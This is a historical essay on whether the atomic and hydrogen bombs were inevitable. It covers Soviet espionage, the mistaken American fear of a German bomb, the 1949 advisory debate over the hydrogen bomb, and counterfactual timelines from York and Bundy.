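In 1945 a Soviet team that included Khariton found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Khariton recalled Kurchatov saying that the uranium saved them a year on their first reactor. Holloway says this was an experimental reactor, which started up in December 1946, though Ord describes it as the first plutonium reactor. The reactor built to produce plutonium for bombs followed in June 1948. Most of the early project's uranium came from mines in Eastern Europe, and the government used prisoners as miners and builders in the Soviet Union.

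The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was largely a copy of the American bomb dropped on Nagasaki and had a similar yield, about 20,000 tons of TNT. Yulii Khariton, the chief weapon designer, told the historian David Holloway that he and Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, had chosen the American design because they were under pressure to finish quickly.

Most people were astonished when Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September 1949. A year earlier, the CIA had thought that the Soviets might test a bomb in mid-1950 at the earliest and would probably do so in mid-1953. In November 1945, Groves had told the Senate that they would need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz came closer in 1946, when they estimated five years. But the bomb was late by the Soviets' own schedule, since Kurchatov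 had first promised it for 1947.

Gordin thinks Groves was right about the obstacles. Uranium shortages and ruined industry slowed the Soviet programme more than anything else. But Groves hadn't allowed for how ruthlessly Stalin could direct an economy, and he seems to have ignored the spies, though he knew more about them than any other forecaster. He had just run the only successful project, yet his estimate of how long the Soviet one would take was wrong by more than a decade. His error is a reason to be wary of confident claims that somebody else would have built a technology within a few years.

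### How much time the spies saved

Most estimates of the time that espionage saved fall between one and two years.

| Source | Time saved |
| --- | --- |
| Holloway, reported by Carnegie Corporation of New York | Months or even years |
| OSTI | At least 12 to 18 months |
| Ord, on the usual range of estimates | One to two years |
| Rhodes, cited by Ord | Two years |

These figures aren't fully independent. The OSTI history cites Holloway's book as one of its two sources on the time saved, and Ord relies heavily on Rhodes. Rhodes bases his estimate of two years mainly on plutonium, which the Soviets learned about from spies in March 1943 and would otherwise have learned about in August 1945. That gap is 29 months, but a project with about 50 people couldn't have made full use of the head start.

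Some people think that espionage mattered much more. A book review published by the CIA calls the 1949 test "the direct result" of Soviet infiltration. History News Network's *British spy Melita Norwood helped speed up USSR's atomic bomb programme* reports a biographer's claim that Norwood, a British communist who passed on technical information, sped up the Soviet bomb by five years. Five years seems too many, because the Soviet Union had able physicists and, after August 1945, the Smyth Report. Khariton's team also had to check Fuchs's description in case it was wrong, which used up some of the time it might have saved. Spies also could not provide uranium mines or factories.

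How much the Soviet physicists could have done alone depends partly on how good they were. Holloway stresses that the Soviet Union had built a very strong physics community before the war, which could use the intelligence and could have gone ahead without it, though more slowly. Peierls agrees that Soviet physics as a whole had made great progress but thinks its nuclear physics was not very strong. If he is right, the time saved by the intelligence is probably towards the upper end of the usual range of estimates.

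If the usual estimates are right, the Soviet Union would have tested a bomb in 1950 or 1951 without spies. This suggests that a poorer country could have matched the Americans within about six years without stealing anything, which may support the view that inventions arrive on schedule. But the estimates assume that the United States still built the bomb, used it on Hiroshima and published the Smyth Report, so they don't show when the Soviet Union would have built a bomb if the United States never had.

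Soviet plans from before Hiroshima are a better guide to that question. In May 1945, after the war in Europe had ended and the Soviets had been receiving stolen reports for years, Beria and Kurchatov asked Stalin to expand the project. They wanted about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory, including support staff. A project of that size could have kept learning how to make a bomb, but it could not have produced the material for one.

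## Would the bomb have come without the fear of Germany?

During the war only the United States paid for an atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union began spending heavily on its own only after Hiroshima. Whether the bomb had to arrive in the 1940s therefore depends mostly on why the Americans decided to build it. Many of the scientists who urged them to build it feared that Hitler would get one first. But Germany had ruled out a large effort by the summer of 1942, a few months before the United States began its own. If the bomb came when it did because of that fear, then a mistaken belief made it come early, which would count against the view that it was due at about that time whatever people believed.

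### How the United States came to build it

In July 1939 Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Eugene Wigner, visited Albert Einstein at his summer cottage on Long Island. Germany had just stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it now controlled. According to Not Even Past, a history website, Szilard thought this could only mean that Germany was developing a bomb. He first wanted Einstein to write to the Queen Mother of Belgium, a friend of Einstein's, because the Belgian Congo was rich in uranium. The letter, dated 2 August, went to President Roosevelt instead. Einstein warned him that the new bombs might be too heavy to carry by air and that the United States had no good uranium ore (Library of Congress, 2020).

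The letter achieved rather little. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian told Katja Grace that one of Roosevelt's advisers already knew about fission and used the letter to get the president's attention. Roosevelt set up a small Uranium Committee to fund experiments on whether reactors or bombs could be built in time for the war. By 1941 American officials had concluded that reactors probably could be, but that bombs were probably too difficult to be worth the effort.

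British scientists were more optimistic. In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) told the British government that a bomb was possible. They had no evidence of a German project, but the relevant theory was all in print, so they thought Germany could well be working on one. They also expected the bomb to kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use it. The government set up the MAUD committee that spring to investigate. By the summer of 1941, the committee thought that a bomb could be ready in about two years and that existing aircraft could carry it. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says the committee's report helped the American effort "turn the corner".

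American reviewers had been more hesitant. In the 1941 *Report of the Uranium Committee*, Compton argued that the country must not risk letting an enemy put fission to military use first. But he and his colleagues doubted that fission would matter militarily within two years, and accepted that physicists might be more useful elsewhere. According to OSTI's *The MAUD Report*, Vannevar Bush, who ran much of America's wartime research, received a draft of the British report that July, days after another American review had disappointed him.

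Lyman Briggs, who chaired the Uranium Committee, had filed his copy without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in Britain, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. He won over Ernest Lawrence, a leading American physicist, and, by Wellerstein's account, Bush, although Bush had already seen the draft. Bush then took the work away from Briggs's committee. Roosevelt approved a bigger programme on 9 October 1941, two months before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

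The large sums came a year later. Ord puts spending at $15 million in the first three years and more than a hundred times that in the next three. According to the Congressional Research Service (2009), the project took 0.4% of American GDP and 1% of federal spending in its peak year. Ord's figure for the peak is much lower, about 0.05% of GDP, but his totals imply an average of about 0.3% a year over the last three years, so the higher figure seems right. About 500,000 people worked on the project at some point, four times the peak workforce of 125,000, because so many left and had to be replaced.

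When Vannevar Bush asked for a full bomb programme in late 1942, he expected it to cost $400 million. It cost about $2 billion, more than anyone had agreed to pay.

### What Germany was doing

In December 1941, as the campaign in Russia was going badly, the German authorities ordered a stop to research that wouldn't produce results in time for the war. The army decided to hand its uranium work to a civilian research council. In June 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, concluded from the physicists' estimates that trying to build a bomb was futile. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, note that he then backed the V-2 rocket, which cost 2 billion marks. The whole wartime nuclear programme cost an estimated 10 million marks.

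In *Are you really in a race?*, Haydn Belfield, who studies catastrophic risks, gives three reasons for the decision. Speer and the physicists thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war. Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. Heisenberg also couldn't guarantee that a nuclear explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere.

Popp and colleagues think Germany never started a bomb programme, so it can't be said to have abandoned one. No German physicist gave his government a case for a bomb like the one Frisch and Peierls had given Britain's, so officials had no basis for approving a large project. The best time to start would have been mid-1940, but Germany had just defeated France and didn't seem to need a new weapon. Even an all-out effort begun then would have had only a small chance of producing a few bombs by 1944. The historian Mark Walker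 has a higher opinion of the physicists and thinks they did as much as they could with what they had, but he agrees that the Nazi state never attempted the industrial work.

American fears of a German bomb were peaking just as Germany was turning away from building one. In June 1942 Arthur Compton warned Bush that the Germans might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943.

There were already signs that he was wrong. German journals published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by people a bomb project would almost certainly have needed. Peierls followed these journals from Britain and found them reassuring. In August 1942 he and Klaus Fuchs reported that the recent papers related to bomb work were mostly of minor importance. Flerov had inferred from the absence of American papers that the United States had a bomb project. By the same reasoning, the German papers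 suggested that Germany did not have one. But a government can also publish papers to mislead. When Oppenheimer came across a German paper in March 1944 that seemed to reveal ignorance, he warned that the ignorance might be feigned.

The Allies only gradually became sure that Germany had no bomb. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had decided that the German work wasn't leading to one. General Groves answered in January 1944 that he couldn't rely on that conclusion while there was a definite possibility that it was wrong. In November 1944 the scientists of the Alsos mission, who followed the Allied armies to look for German nuclear work, concluded that Germany had no bomb and wasn't likely to get one soon. Groves seems to have remained unconvinced until the spring of 1945.

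His caution is understandable, given what Hitler might have done with a bomb. But it meant he would accept almost nothing short of Germany's defeat as proof that the race was over.

### The one scientist who left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had come to Los Alamos with the British. In the autumn of 1944 a British colleague told him there was no German programme to deter, and he resigned. According to Belfield, he was the only scientist on the project to do so. Officials worried that others might follow him, and threatened to deport him if he told anyone why he had left.

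Secrecy can't be the whole reason that others stayed. One reader of Belfield's essay pointed out that Rotblat relied on information available to every scientist at Los Alamos. They could all see that the war in Europe would probably end before the bomb was ready. The reader suggested that people who have spent years on a project find it hard to leave when its original purpose disappears. Another reader cited a documentary in which the physicists Robert Wilson and Frank Oppenheimer recalled that nothing seemed able to stop the programme once it was under way.

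By then the project also had a new target in Japan, which was still at war with the United States after Germany surrendered. Popp and colleagues think that the project's cost and momentum had made stopping unthinkable by 1944. Szilard and the other signatories of the July 1945 petition wanted to restrict the bomb's use, but they did not ask the government to give up the weapon. They wanted Japan to have the chance to surrender first and President Truman to decide himself whether to use the bomb, but the petition never reached him.

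This suggests that learning the truth about Germany as late as 1944 would not have prevented the bomb. Someone would have had to correct the mistake by 1942. Belfield thinks that stopping a sprint, a crash programme to get a technology before a rival, is probably harder than not starting one.

### Belfield's missing decade

Belfield argues that the mistaken fear of a German bomb may have brought the bomb forward by perhaps ten years. He thinks the all-out American effort depended on many leading scientists campaigning for the project and then joining it, which they did because they feared a German monopoly. Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan all looked into a bomb and decided against an all-out effort during the war, so he treats the American decision as the exception. After the war, the US government would have found it harder to justify spending 0.4% of GDP on a bomb, and without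 an American bomb, Soviet spies would have had no design to copy.

The first bomb might then have come in the mid-1950s. Belfield wonders whether the Soviet Union might have been more willing to accept international control after Stalin died in March 1953. He presents the later date as plausible and the idea about Stalin as speculation.

Until 1942 the two countries were in similar positions, and the Allies had good reason to worry. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), a shorter version of the argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, accepts that the scientists "were surely right" to press for the sprint in 1942 given what they knew. Belfield argues that with better information they could have chosen differently. At least one of them agreed: Einstein told Newsweek in 1947 that had he known "that the Germans would not succeed", he "would have done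 nothing for the bomb", as 19FortyFive reports.

Einstein's refusal might not have made much difference, however. In *A bomb without Einstein?*, Wellerstein (2014) thinks the United States could easily have built the bomb at around the same time without Einstein. Another part of the government, such as the Navy's research laboratory, would probably have started a similar committee. The letter became famous partly because officials included it in many early editions of the Smyth Report, where it made objecting to the bomb harder by showing that a celebrated pacifist had thought it necessary.

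Wellerstein thinks it unlikely that the United States would have had a bomb ready by July or August 1945 without Britain's intervention in 1941. This is the nearest thing to a historian's estimate of the delay, though he doesn't say when the bomb would have come instead. It also supports Belfield's argument, because the British case began with two refugees in Birmingham who were afraid that Germany was building a bomb. If Wellerstein is right, their fear mattered more than the fear that led to Einstein's letter to Roosevelt.

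The best evidence that Britain might have done this work without the fear of Germany is in the MAUD report, which the Nuclear Museum reproduces. The committee wrote that the effort wouldn't be wasted even if the war ended first, because no nation would want to be "caught without a weapon of such decisive possibilities". So in 1941 some of the people most worried about Germany already thought that rivalry in general was reason enough to build the bomb. But they were writing in the middle of a war, and the British had decided that the project was too hard for Britain to carry out alone, so acting on their argument required an American government willing to pay.

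### Would Japan or the Cold War have been enough?

Without the fear of Germany, the war with Japan might have been a reason to build the bomb. It can't explain the decision of October 1941, which came before Pearl Harbor, but it could in principle have justified the heavy spending that began a year later. *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project* argues that it wouldn't have, because American strategy was to defeat Germany first, and a very expensive project that didn't help do that would have been rejected.

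That is probably right, but the project didn't look so expensive at the time. By Ord's figures, Bush expected it to cost $400 million, about two days of American war spending. A government fighting Japan might have risked that much. Physicists would have been harder to spare than money, since other urgent war work, such as radar, needed them too. The war with Japan seems a good explanation for why the project continued in 1945, but a rather weak one for why it began.

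Rivalry with the Soviet Union is a much more plausible alternative motive for building the bomb. Belfield doubts that the United States would have spent 0.4% of GDP on a bomb in peacetime, but the Apollo programme also reached 0.4% of GDP in its peak year, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2008 dollars, Apollo cost $98 billion in total, compared with $22 billion for the Manhattan Project. Since the United States spent that much to reach the Moon before the Soviet Union, it would probably have spent as much on a weapon that could destroy a city.

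Trying to build a bomb would also have become cheaper. Ord notes that after the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States developed a way of separating uranium that was about 50 times as efficient as the wartime methods.

If the United States had done only small-scale research during the war and begun a full programme when relations with the Soviet Union broke down, that peacetime project might have taken, say, five years. The actual project took just under three years, from September 1942 to the first test.

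| Full programme begins | First bomb after three years | First bomb after five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1946 | 1949 | 1951 |
| 1948 | 1951 | 1953 |
| 1950 | 1953 | 1955 |

These dates are only illustrations, but they suggest a delay of four to ten years, with Belfield's decade at the top of that range. In most of these cases the bomb would have arrived while Stalin was alive or within months of his death.

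The Soviet Union might conceivably have built the first bomb, but it's hard to see why Stalin would have expanded his small project so much without an American bomb to match.

It is also not obvious that a later bomb would have been easier to control. Belfield blames the failure of the early talks on both Stalin and American indifference, and Stalin's death would have removed only the first obstacle. Wellerstein told Grace that international control was a popular idea just after the war, even among military men, and that people gave it up as relations with the Soviet Union worsened. In September 1945 Bush wrote to Truman that the choice was between a secret arms race and international collaboration. A bomb that first appeared in 1953 would have come after that moment, in the middle of the Cold War. Stalin's successors might have been easier to deal with, but they would have faced an American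 government that had spent years preparing to fight the Soviet Union.

### Mistaken races and real ones

Belfield's other main example is the missile gap of the late 1950s. The Gaither Report, an official American study, warned of it in November 1957. According to Belfield, the Soviets decided in 1958 not to build up a large missile force. Ellsberg thought they could have produced many more missiles if they had wanted, so he lost confidence in both the missile estimates and his belief that the Soviet government was bent on world conquest.

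The Army and Navy had doubted the missile gap, but others sidelined their objections. A 1961 estimate then disproved the gap, and officials classified it above Top Secret. The United States kept building missiles even after learning the truth, as it had with the atomic bomb. During the earlier scare over a bomber gap, the Soviet planes that alarmed American officials had design flaws that kept them from reaching the continental United States.

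One reader objected that Belfield had built his lessons on two cases that fitted them and mentioned the contrary ones only briefly. Belfield agreed that the essay would be inadequate as evidence of a general pattern. He said he had not tried to find out whether countries more often mistakenly sprint or mistakenly fail to sprint. He wanted researchers to remember Szilard and Ellsberg when they felt pressure to join a race, and to check that the race was real. He suspected that overestimating a rival is more common, because governments fear the worst and armed forces can use a frightening rival to get more money, but he called this an open question.

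The table includes his counterexamples.

| Case | What governments believed | What was true | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German atomic bomb, 1942 | Germany might be ahead | Germany had no large programme | Overestimate |
| Soviet atomic bomb, late 1940s | About a decade away, on one American estimate | Tested in August 1949 | Underestimate |
| Soviet bombers, mid-1950s | Hundreds of long-range bombers | 30 of the M-4 type in 1956 | Overestimate |
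| Soviet missiles, about 1960 | Several hundred | Four in 1961 | Overestimate |
| Dreadnought battleships, early 1900s | Rivals were building them | They were | Perhaps none |

In the 1940s the Americans exaggerated the German bomb programme, and some of them then underestimated the Soviet one. Someone who had learned from the German case to distrust all claims of a race would have misjudged the Soviet Union.

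### Sooner or later, but not necessarily in 1945

The discovery of fission probably didn't depend on anyone's fears. Ernest Lawrence wrote soon after the war that Philip Abelson, a young American physicist, had been about to find it, and that Americans would have done so within weeks if the Germans had kept their discovery secret. Lawrence was arguing against scientific secrecy, so he had a reason to make the discovery sound easy. But Wellerstein also thinks someone else would soon have found it, since French and American groups were doing similar experiments. Once fission was known, several powerful states would have had good reason to want a bomb as long as they distrusted one another. So it was very likely that someone would eventually build one, whatever Germany did.

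The claim that the bomb would have arrived when it did is much less certain. The United States might well have had no bomb in 1945 if Frisch and Peierls had not been worried about Germany, or if Oliphant had stayed in Britain. The claim that the bomb would have come within "a few years" anyway is probably true if that means ten years, but probably not if it means three, as people usually intend when they say that somebody else would have built it.

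We can't use the Manhattan Project to test the claim that the bomb would have arrived despite efforts to prevent it, because no government was trying to prevent the bomb from existing. The Allies did try to keep it from Germany, by sabotaging the heavy-water plant in Norway and by winning the war, but they were building one themselves.

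## The hydrogen bomb: a danger debated before the weapon existed

The hydrogen bomb is a better test than the atomic bomb of the claim that dangerous inventions are inevitable. In October 1949, the American government's leading scientific advisers described the danger in writing and recommended against the weapon, more than a year before anyone knew how to build it. The United States also faced a real rival in the Soviet Union, which had tested an atomic bomb that August and was already studying the hydrogen bomb, whereas wartime Germany had no large atomic programme.

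As Galison and Bernstein note in *In Any Light* (1989), virtually no scientist had challenged the development of the atomic bomb before Germany's defeat. By 1949 scientists were arguing fiercely about the hydrogen bomb while it was still only a possibility, and some of them had changed their positions. Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer supported work on the weapon during the war, opposed it in late 1945 and supported it again from 1947. Ernest Lawrence opposed it on moral grounds in 1945 and campaigned for it in 1949.

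Edward Teller was the hydrogen bomb's most consistent supporter. In October 1945, seven years before the first test, he wrote to Fermi that if such a bomb was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it", and that they could only delay it by some years. This is the weakest form of the inevitability thesis, which claims only that the technology will arrive eventually. Much of the later debate was about whether the delay would have been worthwhile.

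### The advice of October 1949

On 5 October 1949 Lewis Strauss urged his colleagues on the Atomic Energy Commission, the five-member body that ran the American weapons programme, to respond to the Soviet test with an intensive effort to build the hydrogen bomb, then called the "super". The commission asked for advice from its scientific advisers, a committee of nine under Oppenheimer. Eight of them met in Washington on 29 and 30 October.

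The General Advisory Committee (1949) estimated that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, so its members were opposing a weapon they thought could probably be built. It took the United States three years. The members expected no limit on the bomb's size except the difficulty of delivering it.

None of the eight would endorse an all-out effort, and all hoped the world could avoid the weapon. But in the same report they called for more work on atomic bombs for battlefield use and supported a test, already planned for 1951, of an atomic bomb that used a little fusion.

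They disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unconditional commitment not to build the weapon. In the majority annex they warned that it might become "a weapon of genocide". They thought it far from certain that the Soviet Union would have one within ten years. They also argued that an American programme would not deter the Soviet Union from building one, and that the United States could retaliate about as effectively with atomic bombs. They hoped American restraint would set an example that would limit "the totality of war".

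Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed a separate annex. They used stronger moral language, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but their proposal was more conditional. They wanted Truman to declare that developing the weapon was wrong and invite other countries to join a pledge not to do so. They expected that the United States would probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge, even without inspectors. According to Galison and Bernstein, Fermi reluctantly accepted that the United States would have to build the bomb if the Soviet Union did.

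The majority's plan therefore relied on Soviet leaders following an American example, while Fermi and Rabi wanted a promise that the United States could check. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, could not understand why an example would restrain Stalin. McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, reviewed the episode in The New York Review of Books in 1982 and found that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave a solid reason why it would.

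In 1954, at the hearing that led to the loss of his security clearance, Oppenheimer testified that he and his colleagues had not meant their opposition to the hydrogen bomb to be permanent. Time's *THE OPPENHEIMER CASE* records that his questioner then quoted the majority annex, in which they had written that "a super bomb should never be produced". Oppenheimer conceded that they had opposed the programme itself, not just a crash effort.

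### The case for building it

The five commissioners were divided too. They sent Truman their views on 9 November, in *The Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission (Lilienthal) to President Truman* (1949). Chairman David Lilienthal and two others advised against developing the weapon at that time. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controls on weapons of mass destruction, and to build the bomb if that failed.

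All five agreed that the Soviet Union could probably develop the weapon about as fast as the United States, and that American instruments would detect its first test. They also agreed that by 1956 hydrogen bombs might not add much to the destruction the United States could already inflict in retaliation. Henry Smyth, a physicist who sided with Lilienthal, pointed out that a decision to wait would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

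On 25 November, in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) urged Truman to go ahead with the bomb "at highest priority". He no longer mentioned a secret approach to Moscow. He argued that Soviet scientists knew the principle and might be close to finishing if they had started some years earlier, and that a "government of atheists" would not hold back on moral grounds. He warned that if the United States alone renounced the weapon, the Soviet Union could easily become the only country with it. He reminded Truman that some of the advisers now opposing the bomb had recommended research on it in June 1945.

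The military agreed with his conclusion. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told the defence secretary, Louis Johnson, that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not. They added that others would not stop developing it if the United States held back. They were claiming, or nearly claiming, that the weapon would arrive on schedule regardless of the American decision, and they did so in one sentence without giving evidence.

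Truman apparently first heard of the hydrogen bomb in early October 1949. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* quotes his complaint that the military was "blitzing" him into it, but adds that he seems to have had little doubt about his decision. He asked Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal to advise him. By 19 January he had told Acheson that the Joint Chiefs' position made good sense.

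The three advisers met Truman for seven minutes on 31 January 1950. By the best-known account, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" They nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice. Bundy traces this story to Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, whose account was secondhand and probably came from Acheson soon after the meeting. In an extract published by Oxford University Press, Truman asks, "What the hell are we waiting for?" He may have said both, and in either version he had made up his mind before the meeting.

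If Truman did ask about the Russians, he asked only whether they could build the weapon, and the commissioners had already told him that the Russians probably could. He didn't ask whether they would build it if the United States didn't, or whether they might agree not to, and the inevitability thesis depends on those answers.

Truman's first order was narrower than the headlines suggested. In a letter to Lilienthal, he told the commission to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was technically feasible (*Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*, 1950). In public, he said he had told the commission to "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In early March, he secretly ordered an all-out effort to build it.

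### Five countries in sixteen years

Nobody had a workable design for a hydrogen bomb until early 1951, when Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found one. The United States tested it in the Pacific on 1 November 1952, and the explosion was about 1,000 times as powerful as those of the first atomic bombs.

| Country | First atomic bomb | First true hydrogen bomb | Years between | Possible help from outside |
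| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 1945 | 1952 | 7 | None from a country that had already succeeded |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 1955 | 6 | Espionage on early American ideas; proof that it worked; perhaps fallout |
| Britain | 1952 | 1957 | 5 | Wartime work at Los Alamos; proof that it worked |
| China | 1964 | 1967 | 3 | Proof that it worked; other help is disputed |
| France | 1960 | 1968 | 8 | Proof that it worked; a hint from a British scientist |

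The table leaves out the Soviet weapon of August 1953, which got only part of its energy from fusion. *The Soviet Response* puts its yield at 400 kilotons and notes that an aircraft could carry it, unlike the American device of 1952. But the United States had already tested a more powerful bomb that used only fission. The Soviet Union did not test a bomb in the same class as the American device until November 1955.

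Historians have argued most about how independent the Soviet programme was. Klaus Fuchs told the Soviets what he knew of American work on the hydrogen bomb, and they received such information throughout the late 1940s, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (2014). In *Thermonuclear Milestones* (1996), the Russian weapons physicist German Goncharov accepts that espionage helped the early theoretical work but says that Soviet scientists developed many important ideas on their own. Fuchs left Los Alamos in 1946, five years before Teller and Ulam's breakthrough, so he can't have learned of it there.

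The Soviets may also have learned about the design from the fallout of the 1952 test. Winds spread radioactive debris from such tests around the world, and scientists can learn something about a bomb by analysing it. In 1990, two American writers, Hirsch and Mathews, suggested that the fallout had given away the secret. Several Soviet participants have denied this, and *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb* (Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov, 1996) replies to the claim. But nobody disputes that from November 1952 the Soviets knew a much larger explosion was possible.

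American law largely shut Britain out of this work, and British scientists arrived at their own design. But some of them had worked at Los Alamos, and they all knew that two other countries had succeeded. Chinese accounts describe China's bomb as home-grown, built after Soviet advisers had left. Some Western writers suspect that China learned from Fuchs or from the fallout of other countries' tests, but they have published little evidence. France took the longest. By French accounts, a British weapons scientist indicated to French scientists in 1967 which of their ideas was right, and France tested a hydrogen bomb the following year.

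The United States is the only country that built a hydrogen bomb without knowing that someone else had already done it. The other four cases show how hard it is to stop a weapon from spreading among countries that already have atomic bombs. They can't show that any of those countries would have invented it on its own, though the evidence is strongest for the Soviet Union, which was working seriously on the weapon before the American test.

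### What if the United States had waited?

Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, worked out what might have happened if Truman had followed his scientific advisers. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, he assumes that the United States holds back from developing the hydrogen bomb but keeps improving its atomic bombs, while the Soviet Union ignores this restraint. In his scenario, the Soviet test of August 1953 then alarms the Americans into starting a crash programme.

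The United States took just under three years from Truman's decision to its first test. If it had started in August 1953 instead, the same pace would have produced a test in about April 1956. York thinks September 1955 was also possible, because the Americans would by then have had faster computers, results from the small fusion experiment of 1951 and broader political support.

| | First American hydrogen bomb | First Soviet hydrogen bomb |
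| --- | --- | --- |
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's worst plausible case | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable case | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |

In the worst case, the two countries would have tested within a few months of each other. York argues that this would hardly have mattered, because building a large number of weapons takes several years after a first test, and the United States had the greater production capacity and a large stock of atomic bombs. He thinks the Soviets would probably have tested even later without the 1952 American test to spur them on and perhaps give them fallout to analyze.

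York also describes a more hopeful possibility, in which the invention came so late that Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin, could have agreed to do without the hydrogen bomb. He puts the chance at much less than even, but thinks it was worth a small risk.

His dates support the inevitability thesis more than he seems to have intended. In both the worst case and the most probable one, American restraint delays the first hydrogen bomb by only about three years, and the first country to build it may be the United States itself, after reversing its decision.

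York was also writing with hindsight. In January 1950 nobody in Washington could know that the Soviet Union would need almost six more years to build a hydrogen bomb, and Strauss feared that it might be nearly finished. But both groups of advisers had already argued in October 1949, without hindsight, that American atomic bombs would be an adequate answer.

Bundy finds York's technical case persuasive but doubts that a president could have acted on it. If Truman had unilaterally renounced the weapon and the Soviets had then appeared to make a breakthrough, he would have suffered enormous political damage. Bundy thinks Truman decided correctly given the choice his advisers presented, but faults them for presenting the wrong choice.

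### The test ban that nobody proposed

Bundy's alternative is a ban on testing hydrogen bombs. Scientists in both countries could have continued their theoretical work. Stalin would never have accepted inspectors, but the ban would not have required them, because each side could have watched for the other's explosions from outside, as American instruments had detected the Soviet atomic test. The advisers had concluded that without a test nobody could be confident the weapon worked, so a cheater would have had to either risk detection or rely on a bomb that might fail.

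York's argument implies that this proposal was less risky than it sounds. If the Soviets had broken the ban, the Americans would probably have known at once, and York reckoned they could have caught up before the Soviets had many weapons. In terms of the earlier example of two states and one weapon, York thought a state would gain little by building alone, while the Joint Chiefs, who called sole Soviet possession "intolerable", thought it would gain a great deal. If York was right, the United States could have taken the risk of trusting a promise that it had some means of checking.

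Bundy goes slightly too far when he says that nobody presented such a choice to Truman. In their memorandum of 9 November, the commissioners mentioned the Fermi-Rabi condition and the secret approach to Moscow that Dean and Strauss wanted. Dean sketched how the approach might work, with a public statement to follow if the Soviets refused to talk. But none of them explained to Truman that being able to detect tests could make an agreement possible without inspectors. Bundy found no record of anyone asking Fermi or Rabi to say more.

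He gives several reasons for this neglect. Secrecy kept the group of participants small and left some of them badly informed. George Kennan, the State Department's senior policy planner, did not know how many atomic bombs his own country had. The participants had also come to see one another as enemies. On 21 October Oppenheimer said that exploring the weapon was unavoidable, but by the end of the month he flatly opposed developing it. Above all, Truman and Acheson had learned to distrust the Soviet Union, and they feared it more than a weapon that nobody yet knew how to make.

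The opportunity lasted until the first test. In early 1952 Vannevar Bush urged Acheson not to let it pass, and a State Department panel under Oppenheimer argued unsuccessfully for postponing the test. By then the programme had a working design and strong political support, and Bundy thinks Acheson was almost certainly right to think it could not be stopped.

The ban would have been harder to draft than Bundy suggests. The advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb wanted to go ahead with the 1951 test of an atomic bomb that used a little fusion, and Bundy's wording would probably have prohibited that test. The negotiators would have had to allow small amounts of fusion and forbid large ones, and the Soviet weapon of 1953 fell in between.

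### Would Stalin have stopped?

Soviet sources give little reason to think that American restraint alone would have stopped Stalin. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who contributed most to the Soviet weapon, joined a group working on it in 1948. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and his circle would have taken an American decision to hold back as a trick, or as a sign of weakness or stupidity. Strauss had made much the same prediction to Truman. Bundy, too, found no evidence that the Soviet government ever hesitated.

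The timing of the Soviet decisions suggests that they were a response to Truman's, but doesn't prove it. Goncharov (1996), in *Thermonuclear Milestones*, reports that the committee in charge of the Soviet bomb discussed the weapon within four days of Truman's decision. On 26 February 1950 the Soviet government ordered its laboratories to develop two designs. It might well have done this anyway, since it had been studying the weapon for years and had successfully tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. The Nuclear Museum traces the high-priority programme to that success. But Truman had announced his decision publicly, and a meeting within four days looks rather like a response. If so, the two governments were in a security dilemma as well as a race.

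Sakharov's account is strong evidence against the majority's plan, because that plan depended on Stalin being impressed by an example. It is much weaker evidence against a test ban. The Soviets were behind in 1950, so a ban would have benefited them by keeping the United States from getting the weapon first. Stalin might still have refused, as he had refused the American plan of 1946, but that plan involved international control and inspection, and Bundy's ban would not have. If he had accepted, the ban would have had to last only about three years to still be in force when he died.

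### What each position can claim

Neither superpower tried to prevent the hydrogen bomb, so its arrival does not show that dangerous inventions come despite efforts to prevent them. People who think such inventions are inevitable can still point out that all five countries with atomic bombs by 1964 had hydrogen bombs by 1968, despite a clear written warning. York's dates also suggest that the United States could not have delayed the weapon for long by holding back alone.

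Those who emphasise choice can say that the American decision was far from automatic. The eight advisers unanimously opposed an all-out effort, the commissioners split three to two against the weapon, and Truman decided in four months without a public debate. But Lilienthal's side had no answer that satisfied Acheson, and Congress and the military would probably have raised the question again after any sign of Soviet progress.

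Rivalry explains the behaviour of the two superpowers better than it explains Britain's. In June 1954 British ministers concluded that they had to strengthen the country's position as a world power, partly in the hope of influencing others. They wanted the hydrogen bomb at least as much for its effect on their American allies as for any decisive advantage over an enemy.

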